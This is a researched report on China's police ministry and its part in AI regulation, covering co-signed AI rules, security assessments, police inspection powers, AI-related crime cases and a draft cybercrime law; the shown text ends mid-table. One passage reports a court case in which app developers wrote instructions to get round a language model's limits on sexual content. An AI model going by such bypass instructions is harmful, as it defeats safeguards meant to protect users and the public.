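# China's Ministry of Public Security and its role in AI regulation

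## The ministry, its officials and its place beside the Cyberspace Administration

The Ministry of Public Security (MPS) is China's national police ministry. It oversees more than 1.9 million officers, and its work includes criminal investigation, traffic, detention centres, counterterrorism and "political security", which means protecting the rule of the Communist Party. It also polices computer networks, which led to its role in regulating AI. The ministry has co-signed most of China's binding rules on AI services, police officers inspect the companies that run those services, and detectives investigate crimes committed with AI tools. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the lead regulator of public AI services and is also responsible for online content and data. The ministry's power relative to the CAC depends partly on the law and partly on practical factors such as manpower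 and the authority to detain people.

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", which causes confusion in English. It is in the ministry's own name (*gong'an* is short for "public *anquan*"), in the name of the Ministry of State Security, and in the Chinese terms for cybersecurity and AI safety. Translators may therefore write either "safety assessment" or "security assessment" for the same legal duty, and the ministry's 11th bureau appears in English as both the Cybersecurity Bureau and the Online Safety Bureau. AI researchers writing in English usually use "safety" for accidents and misbehaving models, and "security" for protection against attackers. A Chinese official who speaks of AI *anquan* may mean either of these, or political stability. In police documents, "security" is usually the better guess.

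### Two lines of authority

The ministry, founded in 1949, is formally a department of the State Council, China's cabinet. It also answers to the Central Political and Legal Affairs Commission, the Party body that directs the police, the courts, the prosecutors and the state security service. This lets the Party leadership set police priorities without going through the premier.

Below the ministry come provincial departments, city and county bureaus, and neighbourhood police stations. Chinese law calls all of them "public security organs". A provincial department answers to both the provincial government and the ministry in Beijing. The police a company meets are therefore mostly local. In September 2026 the ministry published ten model cases from that year's network-security campaign, handled by provincial or local forces in places such as Suqian, Wuhu and Nanchang. The state news agency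 carried the ministry's statement as 新华网's *公安机关深入开展“护网—2026”专项工作 全力强化网络空间安全保护和综合治理* (2026).

### Wang Xiaohong and the officials below

Wang Xiaohong has been minister since June 2022. Born in Fuzhou in 1957, Wang rose through the police of Fujian province, ran the police in Henan and then in Beijing, and is widely thought to be a political ally of Xi Jinping. Wang's other posts give the ministry more standing than its formal rank does. Since June 2022 Wang has also been deputy secretary of the Political and Legal Affairs Commission, the Party body that supervises the police. Wang has been a member of the Party's Secretariat since October 2022 and a state councilor, a grade above an ordinary minister, since March 2023.

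The minister's views on AI are harder to establish. An obvious recent occasion to state them was his speech on 30 November 2026 in Hong Kong, at the opening of the General Assembly of Interpol, the international police organisation. Xinhua's summaries of the speech, published in Chinese as 新华网's *国际刑警组织第94届全体大会在香港开幕 王小洪出席并致辞* (2026) and in English as People's Daily Online's *China calls for global security governance cooperation under Interpol framework* (2026), both identify Wang as state councilor and minister. In both, he offers cooperation, innovation, the rule of law and shared gains, but neither mentions AI. Because these are short summaries of a longer speech, the omission is weak evidence.

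According to *香江畔共绘全球安全“同心圆”* (奚 and 肖, 2026), delegates resolved on the assembly's last day to step up police cooperation against crime and terrorism carried out with AI. The resolution recommends that member forces share more intelligence and work with technology companies and AI developers to detect such crimes.

Wang's clearest known position on AI dates from 2024 and concerns its use by the police. Wang called on them to upgrade their equipment and move towards predictive policing by building more advanced AI into surveillance systems. Little can be inferred from this about how the minister would regulate other people's AI.

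Officials one level down have spoken more concretely. Jiang Guoli, head of the ministry's Criminal Investigation Bureau, told a press conference in July 2026 that crimes involving AI can invade privacy, erode public trust and even endanger national security. According to Xinhua's *China intensifies fight against AI-enabled crimes* (2026), he also cited the labelling rules the ministry had issued with other agencies and said the ministry was advancing legislation on cybercrime.

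But Jiang's bureau pursues criminals. The Cybersecurity Bureau and the network-security units under it in local police forces handle routine supervision of networks. Those units tested more than 1,500 AI applications in roughly the first half of 2026, according to the ministry's count in 千龙网's *公安部：发现整改百万余个网络安全隐患* (2026), a Beijing Daily report.

Who oversees that work at vice-ministerial level is less clear, because the ministry's leadership changed twice in the autumn of 2026 and the announcements did not assign portfolios:

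- Qin Yunbiao became a vice minister in September while also serving as a vice mayor of Beijing and the city's police chief, as 法治网's *北京市副市长、市公安局局长秦运彪任公安部党委委员、副部长* (2026) reported.
- Lü Wuqin followed in November, by a State Council decision published in 人民网's *国务院任免国家工作人员* (2026). Lü's earlier posts were in audit, food and drug crime, publicity and customs smuggling, according to 财新网's *人事观察｜七个月两度履新 59岁吕武钦任公安部副部长* (2026), a personnel column at the business outlet Caixin.

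Nothing in either career, as those reports describe it, points to network security.

### Who supervises what

The basic division of labour comes from the Cybersecurity Law, which China's legislature passed in 2016 and amended in October 2025, with effect from January 2026. Under the law, the CAC plans and coordinates cybersecurity work as a whole. The public security authorities and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which regulates telecoms, protect and supervise networks "within the scope of their responsibilities".

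That phrase leaves much unspecified, and other laws and regulations supply the details. Roughly, the CAC looks after content, data and AI services offered to the public. MIIT licenses telecoms businesses and regulates industry. The MPS deals with protecting networks against attack, and with crime. Since September 2021 it has also supervised the protection of critical information infrastructure, such as the systems that power grids and banks depend on.

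The 2025 amendments did not change this division of responsibilities for AI. *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*, a translation from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, summarizes the new AI language as state support for using AI to strengthen cybersecurity and for making AI programs themselves more secure. The amended law also places cybersecurity work under the leadership of the Communist Party, which gives the CAC an advantage because it is also a Party office. "Cyberspace Administration of China" is the public, regulatory name of the office of the Party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, as CSIS, a Washington think tank, explains in its introduction to one of the CAC's policy essays. Xi Jinping, the country's top leader, chairs that commission, so the CAC coordinates other ministries as the staff of a body he leads.

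The ministry accepts this order, at least in its public statements. In the September 2026 statement carried by 新华网, it says it makes rules under the commission's "unified leadership". It lists the 2026 measures on police inspections as its own, and two further sets of rules, on data risk assessments and cybersecurity labels, as joint work with other departments. This fits the law, as the ministry writes the rules for its own officers and works with other agencies on rules that affect their areas of responsibility. In May 2026 it also issued rules with the CAC and others on services that distribute online content through several channels at once.

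The CAC's coordinating role does not give it command over local police, who take orders from their own superiors and local governments. The two agencies' work can also overlap. In the first half of 2026, they and other departments ran joint campaigns on personal data. According to figures carried by 千龙网, the authorities publicly named 470 mobile apps for unlawful data collection and took down 139 that had failed to fix their violations. An app maker in that position has to satisfy both regulators, though only the ministry has police powers.

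### The other security ministry

The MPS, which has a police station in every neighbourhood, is separate from the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, though foreign readers often confuse the two. The state created the Ministry of State Security in 1983 and gave it most of the counterintelligence work that the police had done until then. The MPS still does some counterintelligence, and political security remains one of its core functions.

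The intelligence minister has been the more outspoken of the two on AI. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the Minister of State Security, called for a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks in an article in a CAC magazine. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) summarises the article. Chen warned that hostile forces use generative AI and automated accounts to spread political rumours cheaply and on a large scale, that AI makes it easier to find weak points in computer systems, and that some Chinese users leak sensitive data by entering it into foreign AI products. He proposed a platform to monitor AI risks and give early warnings, stronger security reviews, closer coordination between departments, and faster work on AI-specific laws, among other measures.

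According to the translator David Cowhig's summary in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026), State Security fears that networks producing persuasive, human-seeming text at industrial scale could threaten the Party's hold on government. Such a political threat falls under *anquan* in its widest sense. Chen's article is a proposal, however, and gives State Security no new authority over AI companies. The MPS already has such authority.

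### Graded networks, and punishment without trial

The police-run Multi-Level Protection Scheme (MLPS) sorts computer networks into five levels and sets security duties for each. A network's level depends on who or what would be harmed, and how badly, if someone damaged or hijacked it. Level 1 covers harm limited to particular people or organisations. Level 2 covers serious harm to them or some harm to public order. Level 3 starts at serious harm to public order or any harm to national security, and levels 4 and 5 cover graver damage.

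The operator proposes a level and, if it is level 2 or higher, files it with the police, who can object. The operator must then meet the technical and management requirements for that level, which at level 3 include a yearly test by an approved outside firm. The Cybersecurity Law made the scheme a general duty of network operators, so a company offering an AI service has to deal with the police about its servers whether or not any AI rule applies to it.

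The scheme suits firewalls and access logs better than language models. *生成式AI加速演进,新挑战怎么防* (马, 2026) reports that a conference on MLPS technology in Chengdu in January 2026 took up this problem. Wu Jiangxing of the Chinese Academy of Engineering argued there that nobody can rule out flaws in the computing platforms on which AI runs, so the limits of an AI system's security are uncertain from the start. In his view, regulators need a way to measure AI security before they can supervise it with confidence. If Wu is right, the police can learn from an MLPS grade how much a failure would matter, but little about how likely the model is to fail.

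The second tool is administrative punishment. Chinese police can penalise offences that fall short of a crime without a prosecutor or trial. Individuals usually face a warning, a fine or detention of up to 15 days (20 if the police combine several offences). Companies can face warnings, orders to correct the fault, fines and, in serious cases, suspension of business under the laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. A court becomes involved only if the person or company sues to overturn the decision.

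The police use this power on a large scale. In the 2026 campaign they handled 38,000 administrative cases against organisations that had neglected their duties on network security, data security or personal information, according to the ministry's statement in 新华网. Three of the model cases give an idea of the range:

- In Qingdao, criminals took over a technology company's platform and used it to make scam calls. The police punished the company, which had installed no firewall and had not kept the required logs.
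- In Gansu, an amusement park let visitors use its gates and lockers only by face recognition. The police penalised the park and supervised the destruction of the face data it had kept.
- In Kunming, an individual named Liu wrote a script to break into other people's home servers and take data from them. The police dealt with Liu by administrative penalty too.

None of these three cases involved AI, but the same duties bind AI companies. The Qingdao case is probably the most instructive for them, because the police treated the victim of an intrusion as an offender for its weak security. For a small company, such a case is a more immediate threat than a criminal trial, because the local police can open such a case on their own and need to show only that a safeguard was missing.

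### The police as users of AI

The police also use AI extensively. In Wuxi, a city near Shanghai, the public security bureau runs a squad of traffic robots, service robots and more than 20 kinds of specialised robot dog, according to *AI-empowered safety* (Ji, 2026), an article in the state magazine Beijing Review. The bureau developed the robots with eight local AI companies, which makes the police there a customer of the industry they also supervise. The national anti-fraud app now has an AI function that helps people check suspicious content. Police forces across China are also building their own large language models, and Lu, who studied the practice, reports frequent problems with data leaks, biased algorithms and adversarial attacks (inputs designed to fool a model).

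## The AI rules the ministry has co-signed, and the security assessments

China has no general AI law. Its binding AI rules are departmental regulations, each covering one kind of service. The CAC usually drafts them, and other agencies then co-sign. The MPS has co-signed the rules on recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis, generative AI, labelling and facial recognition. All five give the police some role, mostly in very general terms.

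### Four rules on AI services

The oldest of these rules covers recommendation algorithms, the software that decides what a user sees in a news feed, a search result or an online shop. Zhao Kezhi, then the minister, signed *互联网信息服务算法推荐管理规定* (2021) on 31 December 2021. The heads of the CAC, MIIT and the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), which handles competition and consumer protection, also signed. The provisions took effect on 1 March 2022. The CAC had issued the August 2021 draft alone. DigiChina's *Translation* (2022), from a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, lists "More bureaucracies at the table" first among the changes.

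Under the provisions, companies must let users switch off personalised recommendations. They may not use a customer's habits to set unreasonably different prices, and they must protect the pay and rest of workers whose jobs an algorithm assigns. The police come in at four points:

- Article 3 makes them one of the supervising authorities, "on the basis of their respective duties and responsibilities", with the CAC coordinating.
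- Article 23 has them help the CAC sort algorithms into grades.
- Article 28 has them join the CAC in security assessments and inspections, for which companies must keep logs and provide technical and data support.
- Article 31 lets the authorities, police included, "issue a warning or a report of criticism" where no higher law sets a penalty. If a company refuses to correct the fault, or the case is serious, they can fine it 10,000 to 100,000 yuan.

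The next rule covers deep synthesis, the Chinese legal term for using algorithms to generate or alter text, images, audio or video, including deepfakes. The CAC again published the draft alone, in January 2022. MIIT and the MPS, by then under Wang Xiaohong, co-signed *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022) that November, and it took effect on 10 January 2023. Providers must verify users' real identities, review users' inputs and the system's outputs, and label content that could mislead the public. Providers that offer face or voice editing must prompt users to get separate consent from the person whose face or voice they are editing.

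Under Article 21, the CAC, the telecoms regulator and the police "supervise and inspect deep synthesis services according to their duties". If the CAC or another competent department finds a fairly large security risk, it can tell the provider to stop updating information or registering new accounts. Article 22 leaves most penalties to other laws, but for minor public-order offences it names only the police: "public security organs shall impose public security penalties in accordance with law". The police already had that power, so the clause mainly confirms that the power covers deepfakes.

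Seven agencies signed *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), the interim measures on generative AI: the CAC, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC, the economic planning agency), the ministries of education, science, industry and public security, and the broadcasting regulator. The measures took effect on 15 August 2023. Providers must use lawfully sourced training data, keep prohibited content out of the output, and report users who break the law. Article 16 lists the police among eight kinds of department that are to "strengthen management of generative AI services" within their own remits. Article 19 matters more to a company because it lets the competent departments inspect the service and demand an explanation of its training data, labelling rules and algorithms. Where existing laws set no penalty, Article 21 lets these departments warn the provider and eventually "order suspension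 of the relevant services".

This text changed considerably in the three months after the CAC released a draft in April 2023. The draft reached beyond public services and gave providers three months to retrain a model that had produced unlawful content. Zou and Zhang (2025), in *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models*, report that both provisions were dropped after consultation. A line-by-line comparison by the law firm Han Kun, *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》与征求意见稿对比* (2023), shows that the final text also dropped a fine of up to 100,000 yuan and no longer said that security assessments go to the CAC, without naming another recipient.

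The labelling rules are the most recent of the four. The CAC, MIIT, the MPS and the broadcasting regulator issued the *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* in March 2025, with effect from 1 September. AI-generated content must carry a label people can notice and another in the file's metadata. Platforms must check the metadata and warn viewers. A user can ask for a copy without the visible label, but the provider must then keep a record of the recipient for at least six months.

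The labelling rules cover supervision and penalties together in Article 13, which leaves violations to "relevant competent departments such as the Internet Information Office, telecommunications, public security" and broadcasting, under existing laws. Article 12, which is closer to ordinary police work, requires providers to share labelling information to help prevent and combat crime. A metadata tag naming the service that made a fake video is an obvious lead for a fraud investigator.

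### Facial recognition, AI companions and a framework without the police

The ministry co-signed the facial recognition measures with the CAC. Zhuang Rongwen, the head of the CAC, and Wang Xiaohong signed *人脸识别技术应用安全管理办法* (2025) on 13 March 2025, and the measures took effect on 1 June. No other agency signed. As with the earlier rules, the CAC released the draft; it did so in August 2023, according to Baker McKenzie's *New rules issued to further regulate application of face recognition technology* (2025). The measures require informed consent, an impact assessment, and a local filing by anyone holding large volumes of face data, according to *Security Management Measures for the Application of Facial Recognition Technology* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. The entry lists the cyberspace and public security authorities as the enforcers.

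It is less clear whether the MPS co-signed the rules on AI companions. The interim measures on "anthropomorphic interaction services", meaning chatbots that imitate a human personality and keep up an emotional relationship with the user, took effect in July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster attributes them to the CAC "and four other agencies" without naming the four. The MPS may well be one of them, given its record of co-signing AI rules, but that is a guess.

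The ministry co-signed these measures, but the security assessment reports go to the provincial CAC, according to Xie, Ren and Zhou (2026) in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, an overview from Han Kun. A provider must carry out an assessment when it launches a companion service, when new technology changes the service substantially, when it reaches one million registered or 100,000 monthly active users, or when there are possible risks to national security or the public interest. Xie, Ren and Zhou also note that the measures ban virtual intimate relationships for minors and require providers to step in when a user threatens suicide.

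Morrison Foerster lists a 2026 policy framework for AI as the joint work of the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT, so the ministry was not among its issuers. Together, those three agencies cover online regulation, economic planning and industry. The ministry seems to join when a rule needs inspectors or touches on crime, and not necessarily for general AI policy, though one document is weak evidence for that.

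### The security assessment, step by step

All of the AI rules above except those on labelling and facial recognition require a security assessment for at least some services. The general procedure predates all of these rules and comes from provisions that the CAC and the MPS issued in November 2018 with social media in mind. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) gives the full text.

1. **Which services need one.** The legal test is whether a service has "public opinion properties or social mobilization capacity". Forums, blogs, chat rooms, short video, live streaming and mini-apps all count. So does any other service that gives the public a channel for opinions or could move people to take part in a particular activity.
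2. **When.** A company must assess a service that meets the test before launching it, and again before adding new technology that changes it substantially. It must also do so within 30 working days if user numbers jump, if unlawful content spreads in a way that shows its safeguards are weak, or if the CAC or police at city level or above ask in writing.
3. **Who does the work.** The company assesses itself or hires an outside firm. Either way, the company is responsible for the result.
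4. **What it covers.** The company checks its security staffing, real-name verification, user logs, handling of unlawful content, protection of personal data and complaints system. It must also check whether it has a working way to give the CAC technical and data support, and another for helping police and state security bodies investigate.
5. **Where the report goes.** Once the company has fixed any problems it found, it uploads the report to the National Internet Security Management Service Platform, which passes it to the city-level CAC and police.
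6. **What the authorities do next.** Both review the report on paper and can order the company to redo or explain it. Either can inspect the premises if it thinks this necessary, though "in principle" they go together. For a serious risk, provincial authorities bring in experts. If a company refuses to do an assessment at all, the CAC or the police can post a public warning about its service on the platform and place it under inspection.

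The 2018 provisions require the company to submit the report before launch, but they don't require it to wait for approval. They set no deadline for the review, and the review doesn't result in a permit, so a regulator who objects to the report has to act.

The assessment is also a poor fit for language models. It covers accounts, logs, moderators and access for investigators, but little of what the model itself might do. A separate national standard, SAMR's *Cybersecurity technology—Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), has filled some of that gap since it took effect in November 2025.

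### Does the ministry run the assessments?

People often say, with good reason, that the MPS runs the security assessments. In *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*, another Han Kun analysis, Xie Shipo and Zhao Pan (2023) explain that the two agencies share authority on paper, but that in practice companies deal mainly with the police, and the platform that receives the reports belongs to the police.

But the claim is overstated, because the company carries out the assessment and, under Article 14 of the 2018 provisions, the CAC coordinates the work as a whole. The police regularly report to the CAC on their part of it. The CAC also has its own assessment, which began in 2017 with online news services, and MIIT has run a third for telecoms businesses since 2016. Xie and Zhao think the generative AI measures' reference to assessment under "relevant state regulations" may cover more than the 2018 procedure.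 They wrote in 2023 that an AI company might face the police and MIIT assessments as well as the CAC's, and that it was not yet clear whether the three would merge.

Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, a guide for lawyers, by contrast assigns both filing and security assessment to the CAC. The sources probably differ because writers now use "security assessment" to mean different things. The police still receive the 2018 report and do much of the handling, while companies deal with the CAC on the checks specific to AI models.

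The police do not receive algorithm or generative AI filings. To file an algorithm, a company registers its type, its use and a self-assessment in a CAC system. By law the CAC has 30 working days to accept a complete application or explain why it will not, though Xie and Zhao put the usual wait in 2023 at two to three months. The generative AI filing is a separate registration with the provincial CAC. Only the CAC can cancel an algorithm number that a company got by lying.

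### A company launches a chatbot

Suppose a company in Hangzhou wants to offer the Chinese public a general chatbot with built-in search, through a website and an app. Lawyers advise treating such a product as covered because it is open to anyone, even though a conversation between one person and a machine does not look much like a forum. Latham & Watkins' *China's New AI Regulations* (2023) warns that the legal test "could capture almost all internet information services".

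| What it submits | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Security assessment report under the 2018 provisions | City-level CAC and police, through the police platform | Before launch |
| Generative AI filing | Provincial CAC | Before launch |
| Algorithm filing | Central CAC, through its online system | Within 10 working days of starting the service; in practice, before launch |
| Material on how it labels AI content | The authorities handling the filings and the assessment; the app store also checks it | With each submission, and when the app is listed |
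| MLPS filing, if its network is level 2 or higher | Police | Once it has proposed a level |

Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, call the two CAC filings a "dual filing" requirement. Their guidance on how to divide a product between the filings is not quite consistent. Under their general rule, generative algorithms are filed with both levels of the CAC, but their worked example puts only the search and ranking parts in the algorithm filing. The Hangzhou company would be safer including the language model in both filings. Latham & Watkins note that Baidu and iFlytek had registered language models in the central system by mid-2023.

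If the company later gives the chatbot a persona and sells it as a virtual girlfriend, the companion measures also apply, and the company submits another assessment report to the provincial CAC. The measures do not apply to ordinary work assistants or customer-service bots.

The CAC is more likely to hold up the launch, because both of its filings involve a review and the algorithm filing produces a number that the company must display. According to Legal 500, the CAC also began a national campaign in April 2026 against AI services' failure to file and other faults. App stores add another check. Xie and Zhao report that one large store removed nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT-related services on 31 July 2023, two weeks before the generative AI measures took effect.

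### What falls outside

The generative AI measures apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China. A bank that builds a model for its own staff, or a laboratory that trains one and never releases it, needs no generative AI filing. A Chinese developer could therefore use a very capable model in-house without going through any of the procedures in the table that concern the model itself. Ethics review rules in force since March 2026 do cover development. According to Xie, Ren and Zhou, the projects that need outside experts include highly autonomous decision systems for safety-sensitive settings. MLPS also still applies to the network.

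The distinction between internal and public use is unclear. The measures still cover a developer that sells to businesses if those businesses offer the model to their own customers. Xie and Zhao add that a test version with enough users can count as public, as can a product that merely wraps someone else's model. The measures also cover foreign services offered to people in China, and the CAC can have other bodies block those that break the rules.

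The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for the Security Management of Facial Recognition Technology Applications* (2025) do not apply to processing faces for research or for training algorithms. CSET calls this a loophole in its summary of the measures.

### What the signature is worth

The evidence more strongly supports the view that the ministry's signature lends police enforcement power to rules the CAC has written. The signature could also mean that the ministry has a real say in what the rules contain.

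The CAC alone issued the drafts on recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis, generative AI and facial recognition. According to each final order, a CAC meeting adopted the text and the other signatories agreed to it. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan 2024), which draws on conversations with advisers involved in the drafting, attributes the first three sets of rules to particular bureaus inside the CAC. The police clauses mostly repeat powers the police already had. Legal 500 likewise describes the ministry's job as dealing with AI-enabled crime and joining the CAC in enforcement.

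Still, the ministry probably gets a chance to object to a draft. Sheehan found that the CAC circulates drafts to other ministries before and after public comment, and that ministries that co-sign can get something in return. For example, the final algorithm rules gained a ban on using algorithms for monopolistic practices, which he thinks SAMR most likely asked for.

Nobody has traced a clause to the MPS in the same way. The best candidate is Article 19, which was added in the final version of the same rules. It requires services for elderly users to detect and deal with fraud, and fraud against the elderly is a police concern. But the timing of the addition is little evidence that the MPS was behind it. The same rules include an article protecting delivery workers, which Sheehan traces to a magazine exposé and the public anger that followed, not to a ministry.

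The change to the generative AI measures may also reflect MPS influence. The CAC's draft would have sent every security assessment to the CAC, but the final version, which six more agencies signed, including the MPS, dropped that wording. The MPS had an obvious interest in the change because its platform already received such reports, though the wording may have been dropped just to tidy the draft. Under Article 34 of the algorithm provisions, the CAC interprets the text together with MIIT, the MPS and SAMR. This gives the ministry a formal say in what the rules mean after they take effect, whether or not it helped write them.

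## Police inspections, AI crime cases and the draft cybercrime law

The ministry's own inspection rules set out in much more detail than the AI rules it has co-signed what officers may do when they inspect a company. The current version is the Measures for the Supervision and Inspection of Cyberspace Security by Public Security Organs, which the ministry issued alone in August 2026 as Decree No. 176. It replaced a set of 2018 rules on 1 October. According to 新华网's *公安部发布《公安机关网络空间安全监督检查办法》* (2026), which carries the ministry's summary, the ministry changed the rules so that inspections would cover the duties in the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, both passed since 2018.

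The ministry took comments on a draft from 29 November to 28 December 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Measures for Supervision and Inspection of Cyberspace Security by Public Security Organs*. The draft and the final measures both run to 23 articles. The consultation draft differs from the 2018 text, which DigiChina's *Regulations on Internet Security Supervision and Inspection by Public Security Bodies* (2018) gives in translation, in several ways that matter to AI companies:

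| | 2018 rules | 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can face inspection | Internet service providers and organisations that use networks | Also data processors, personal information processors, suppliers of network products, and firms that build or maintain networks |
| Remote probing for weaknesses | Police from county level up | City-level police or above, and not on critical infrastructure |
| Technical attack tests during a visit | Not listed | Listed |
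| Algorithm security duties | Not listed | Listed |
| Compulsory yearly visit | None | Operators of networks at MLPS level 3 or above, and of critical infrastructure |
| Police deadline for rechecking a fixed fault | Three working days | None |

### Who can face an inspection

According to Mok (2026), in *Measures for Monitoring Inspections by Public Security Authorities of Cyberspace Security*, the final measures apply to network operators, data processors, personal information processors and others with legal security duties. Almost every AI company fits at least one of these categories, including a laboratory that trains a model purely for its own use. The police can inspect the laboratory's network and data handling, but the draft sets no standard for how the model itself should behave.

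Under the draft, the police must prioritize inspections of anyone who has offered a service for less than a year, has had a security incident or a criminal case in the past two years, or has received a penalty for neglecting security duties. Many AI start-ups would meet the first criterion. The 2018 rules had nearly the same provision.

### Patrols, visits and remote tests

The lightest form of inspection is the online patrol. Under the draft, officers look through a service's content, scan its systems for vulnerabilities, or test how well it screens out prohibited material. They must tell the company the time and scope of a screening test beforehand, but the draft requires no notice for an ordinary scan. If they find a risk, they must follow up offline, for example with a visit. The draft does not describe how a screening test works, but for a chatbot the obvious method would be to enter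 requests it should refuse and check its responses.

Remote penetration tests are more intrusive because the tester tries to break into a system as a criminal would, which can crash it or expose its data. The draft therefore bars county police from running these tests remotely, requires advance notice, and forbids any disruption of normal operations. The final measures keep the main limit. According to the ministry's summary, only police at city level or above may organise remote vulnerability probes and penetration tests.

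County police can, however, carry out site visits. Under the draft, police from the area where the company has its main place of business conduct the visit. At least two officers must attend, with police identification and a written notice of inspection. They may enter offices and server rooms, question managers, read and copy relevant information, check how the security measures are working, and run technical tests on the spot. Afterwards, the company's representative signs a record of the visit and can add an explanation if the company disputes it. Any refusal to sign is also recorded.

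For an AI company, the power to copy information is probably the most sensitive of these. The draft limits it to information "related to" the matters under inspection, which is broad enough to cover user logs and records of training data. It is unclear whether it would also cover a copy of the model. The police may use what they collect only to maintain cyberspace security and may not pass it to other organisations. They may also hire private security firms to help, which must hand over or delete the data when the inspection ends. People who take part in attack tests for these firms must first undergo background checks.

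The ministry seems to have heard complaints about too many inspections. Under the draft, the police were to coordinate with other regulators and avoid duplicate visits. The final measures go further and require the police to tell the CAC and the industry's regulator before a site visit, and to inspect jointly where possible. They also encourage online patrols to disturb businesses less. Nothing in the ministry's summary suggests that the CAC can stop a police visit.

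### After the inspection

Most inspections that find a problem probably end with a demand to fix it. The draft has a graded set of responses:

- **Correction.** Officers tell the company to remove a risk and note this in the inspection record.
- **Warning letters.** If a risk does not amount to an offence, county police can send the company a "public security reminder letter". City police can write to the regulator of the whole industry. Provincial police can warn the public, without naming a company.
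- **Summonses.** Provincial police can call in the head of a company for a talk about serious network or content risks. For risks to data or personal information, county police can do so.
- **Penalties.** If the company has broken the law, the police punish it under the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law or the Personal Information Protection Law.

The measures set no fines. Chinese ministries can usually impose fines of no more than 100,000 yuan through their own rules, so larger fines have to come from the underlying laws. The worst violations of the Personal Information Protection Law can cost a company up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover.

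### Can the police audit an algorithm?

Article 7 of the draft lists eleven things for officers to check. Several already applied to AI services, such as user logs, MLPS duties, the blocking of prohibited content, and help with criminal investigations. The ninth, which is new, is whether a company has met its "primary responsibility for algorithm security" and has set up management systems and technical measures for algorithmic recommendation. The quoted phrase comes from the 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms, and the item is clearly aimed at news feeds and shopping apps. A chatbot with built-in search would have a ranking system for the police to check, but it is less clear whether the item covers a language model with no such system.

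The final measures appear to keep the algorithm item. The ministry's short summary does not mention algorithms, but it names few of the items that officers check. MLex's *China expands police cybersecurity inspections of data, algorithms under new rules* (2026) reports that the final measures bring algorithms "more explicitly" within police inspections, which matches the draft.

ChinaTechNews's *China Expands Public Security Inspection Powers Across Corporate Networks* (2026) lists "algorithm auditing" among the remote tests that city police may now run, alongside vulnerability scans and penetration tests. This is probably wrong, or at least misleading. In their lists of remote tests, both the draft and the ministry's summary name only vulnerability probes and penetration tests. Each adds the word *deng* (等, "and so on"), so other methods are possible, but neither mentions audits. The most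 likely explanation is that the article merges two provisions, the list of duties that officers check and the list of tests they may run remotely.

To check whether a company is meeting its algorithm duties, an officer can ask for its internal rules, the name of the person responsible and evidence that the safeguards work. An audit would mean examining how the algorithm reaches its results, which takes specialist skills that few county police stations are likely to have.

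The change is modest because the police could already join the CAC in inspecting recommendation algorithms and were testing AI applications before the new measures took effect. A local force can now raise algorithm duties, along with firewalls and logs, during its own routine visits.

### Crimes committed with AI

The inspectors look for missing safeguards, and detectives investigate after someone has used an AI tool to do harm. The ministry's most specific figures on these investigations concern rumours. Jiang Guoli, the ministry's criminal investigation chief, said in July 2026 that police had handled more than 170 cases of rumours made with AI in the first half of the year and dealt with more than 190 people.

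That is little more than one person per case, which suggests that most offenders acted alone rather than in organised groups. The number is also small for a country of China's size, and far below the 38,000 administrative cases from the 2026 network-security campaign. In Chinese police statistics, "dealt with" can mean anything from a warning to an arrest. Police can detain someone without trial for up to ten days for disturbing public order with a false report. Inventing a disaster, an epidemic or a police alert is a crime if it seriously disturbs public order, and carries up to three years in prison, or up to seven if the consequences are grave.

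In an early case, in April 2023, police in Pingliang, Gansu province, found an online article about a train crash that had supposedly killed nine people. More than 20 accounts had posted it on a Baidu blogging platform. The police traced the accounts to a man surnamed Hong and detained him. He had used ChatGPT to rewrite old news stories so that the platform's check for duplicates would not catch them. The deep synthesis rules had been in force for three months, but the police could have pursued the case without them, because spreading a false disaster report was already an offence, with or without AI.

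The police have pursued the operators of an AI service as well as users such as Hong. In September 2025 a court in Shanghai's Xuhui district convicted two people behind Alien Chat, an AI companion app, of producing obscene material for profit. One was sentenced to four years in prison and the other to 18 months. The app ran on someone else's language model, and the court found that the developers had written instructions to bypass the model's limits on sexual content. Both appealed, and a higher court in Shanghai held a hearing in January 2026. The defence argued that the developers had wanted to make the characters more natural companions, not to produce pornography.

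The Shanghai case is more alarming for AI companies than the rumour cases because the trial court treated the developers as the producers of obscene text that appeared in conversations between a user and a machine. The developers' instructions to the model were an important part of the case against them, so a company that simply failed to stop its users from getting round a filter would have a better defence. The prosecution relied on obscenity law, which long predates chatbots, and did not depend on any of the AI rules.

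The CAC works on a much larger scale, mainly on products. Its 2026 campaign acted against some 14,000 AI products. Comparing this figure with Jiang's doesn't show which agency is tougher, because Jiang's counts criminal and public-order cases. An app removed from the app store can return once its owner fixes the fault, while a developer in Shanghai faces years in prison.

### The draft cybercrime law

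So far the police have mostly applied general laws to AI. The draft Cybercrime Prevention and Control Law, a 68-article bill that the ministry published for comment on 31 January 2026, would write AI into a law under police leadership.

Article 4 of the draft's Chinese text, *网络犯罪防治法（征求意见稿）* (2026), is the most important provision for the balance between the ministry and the CAC. It gives the ministry the lead in preventing and controlling cybercrime, whereas the Cybersecurity Law gives the CAC the coordinating role. Article 4 also requires a long list of other departments to "closely cooperate" with the ministry, starting with the CAC and including the regulators of telecoms, finance, markets and broadcasting.

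There is a precedent for this. The 2022 law against telecoms and online fraud also put the police in the lead and gave banks, telecoms companies and internet platforms duties to prevent crime as well as to help solve it. The new bill would extend that model from fraud to cybercrime in general, and it has several articles on AI. Much of what they cover is familiar:

| Article | Subject | Closest existing duty |
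|---|---|---|
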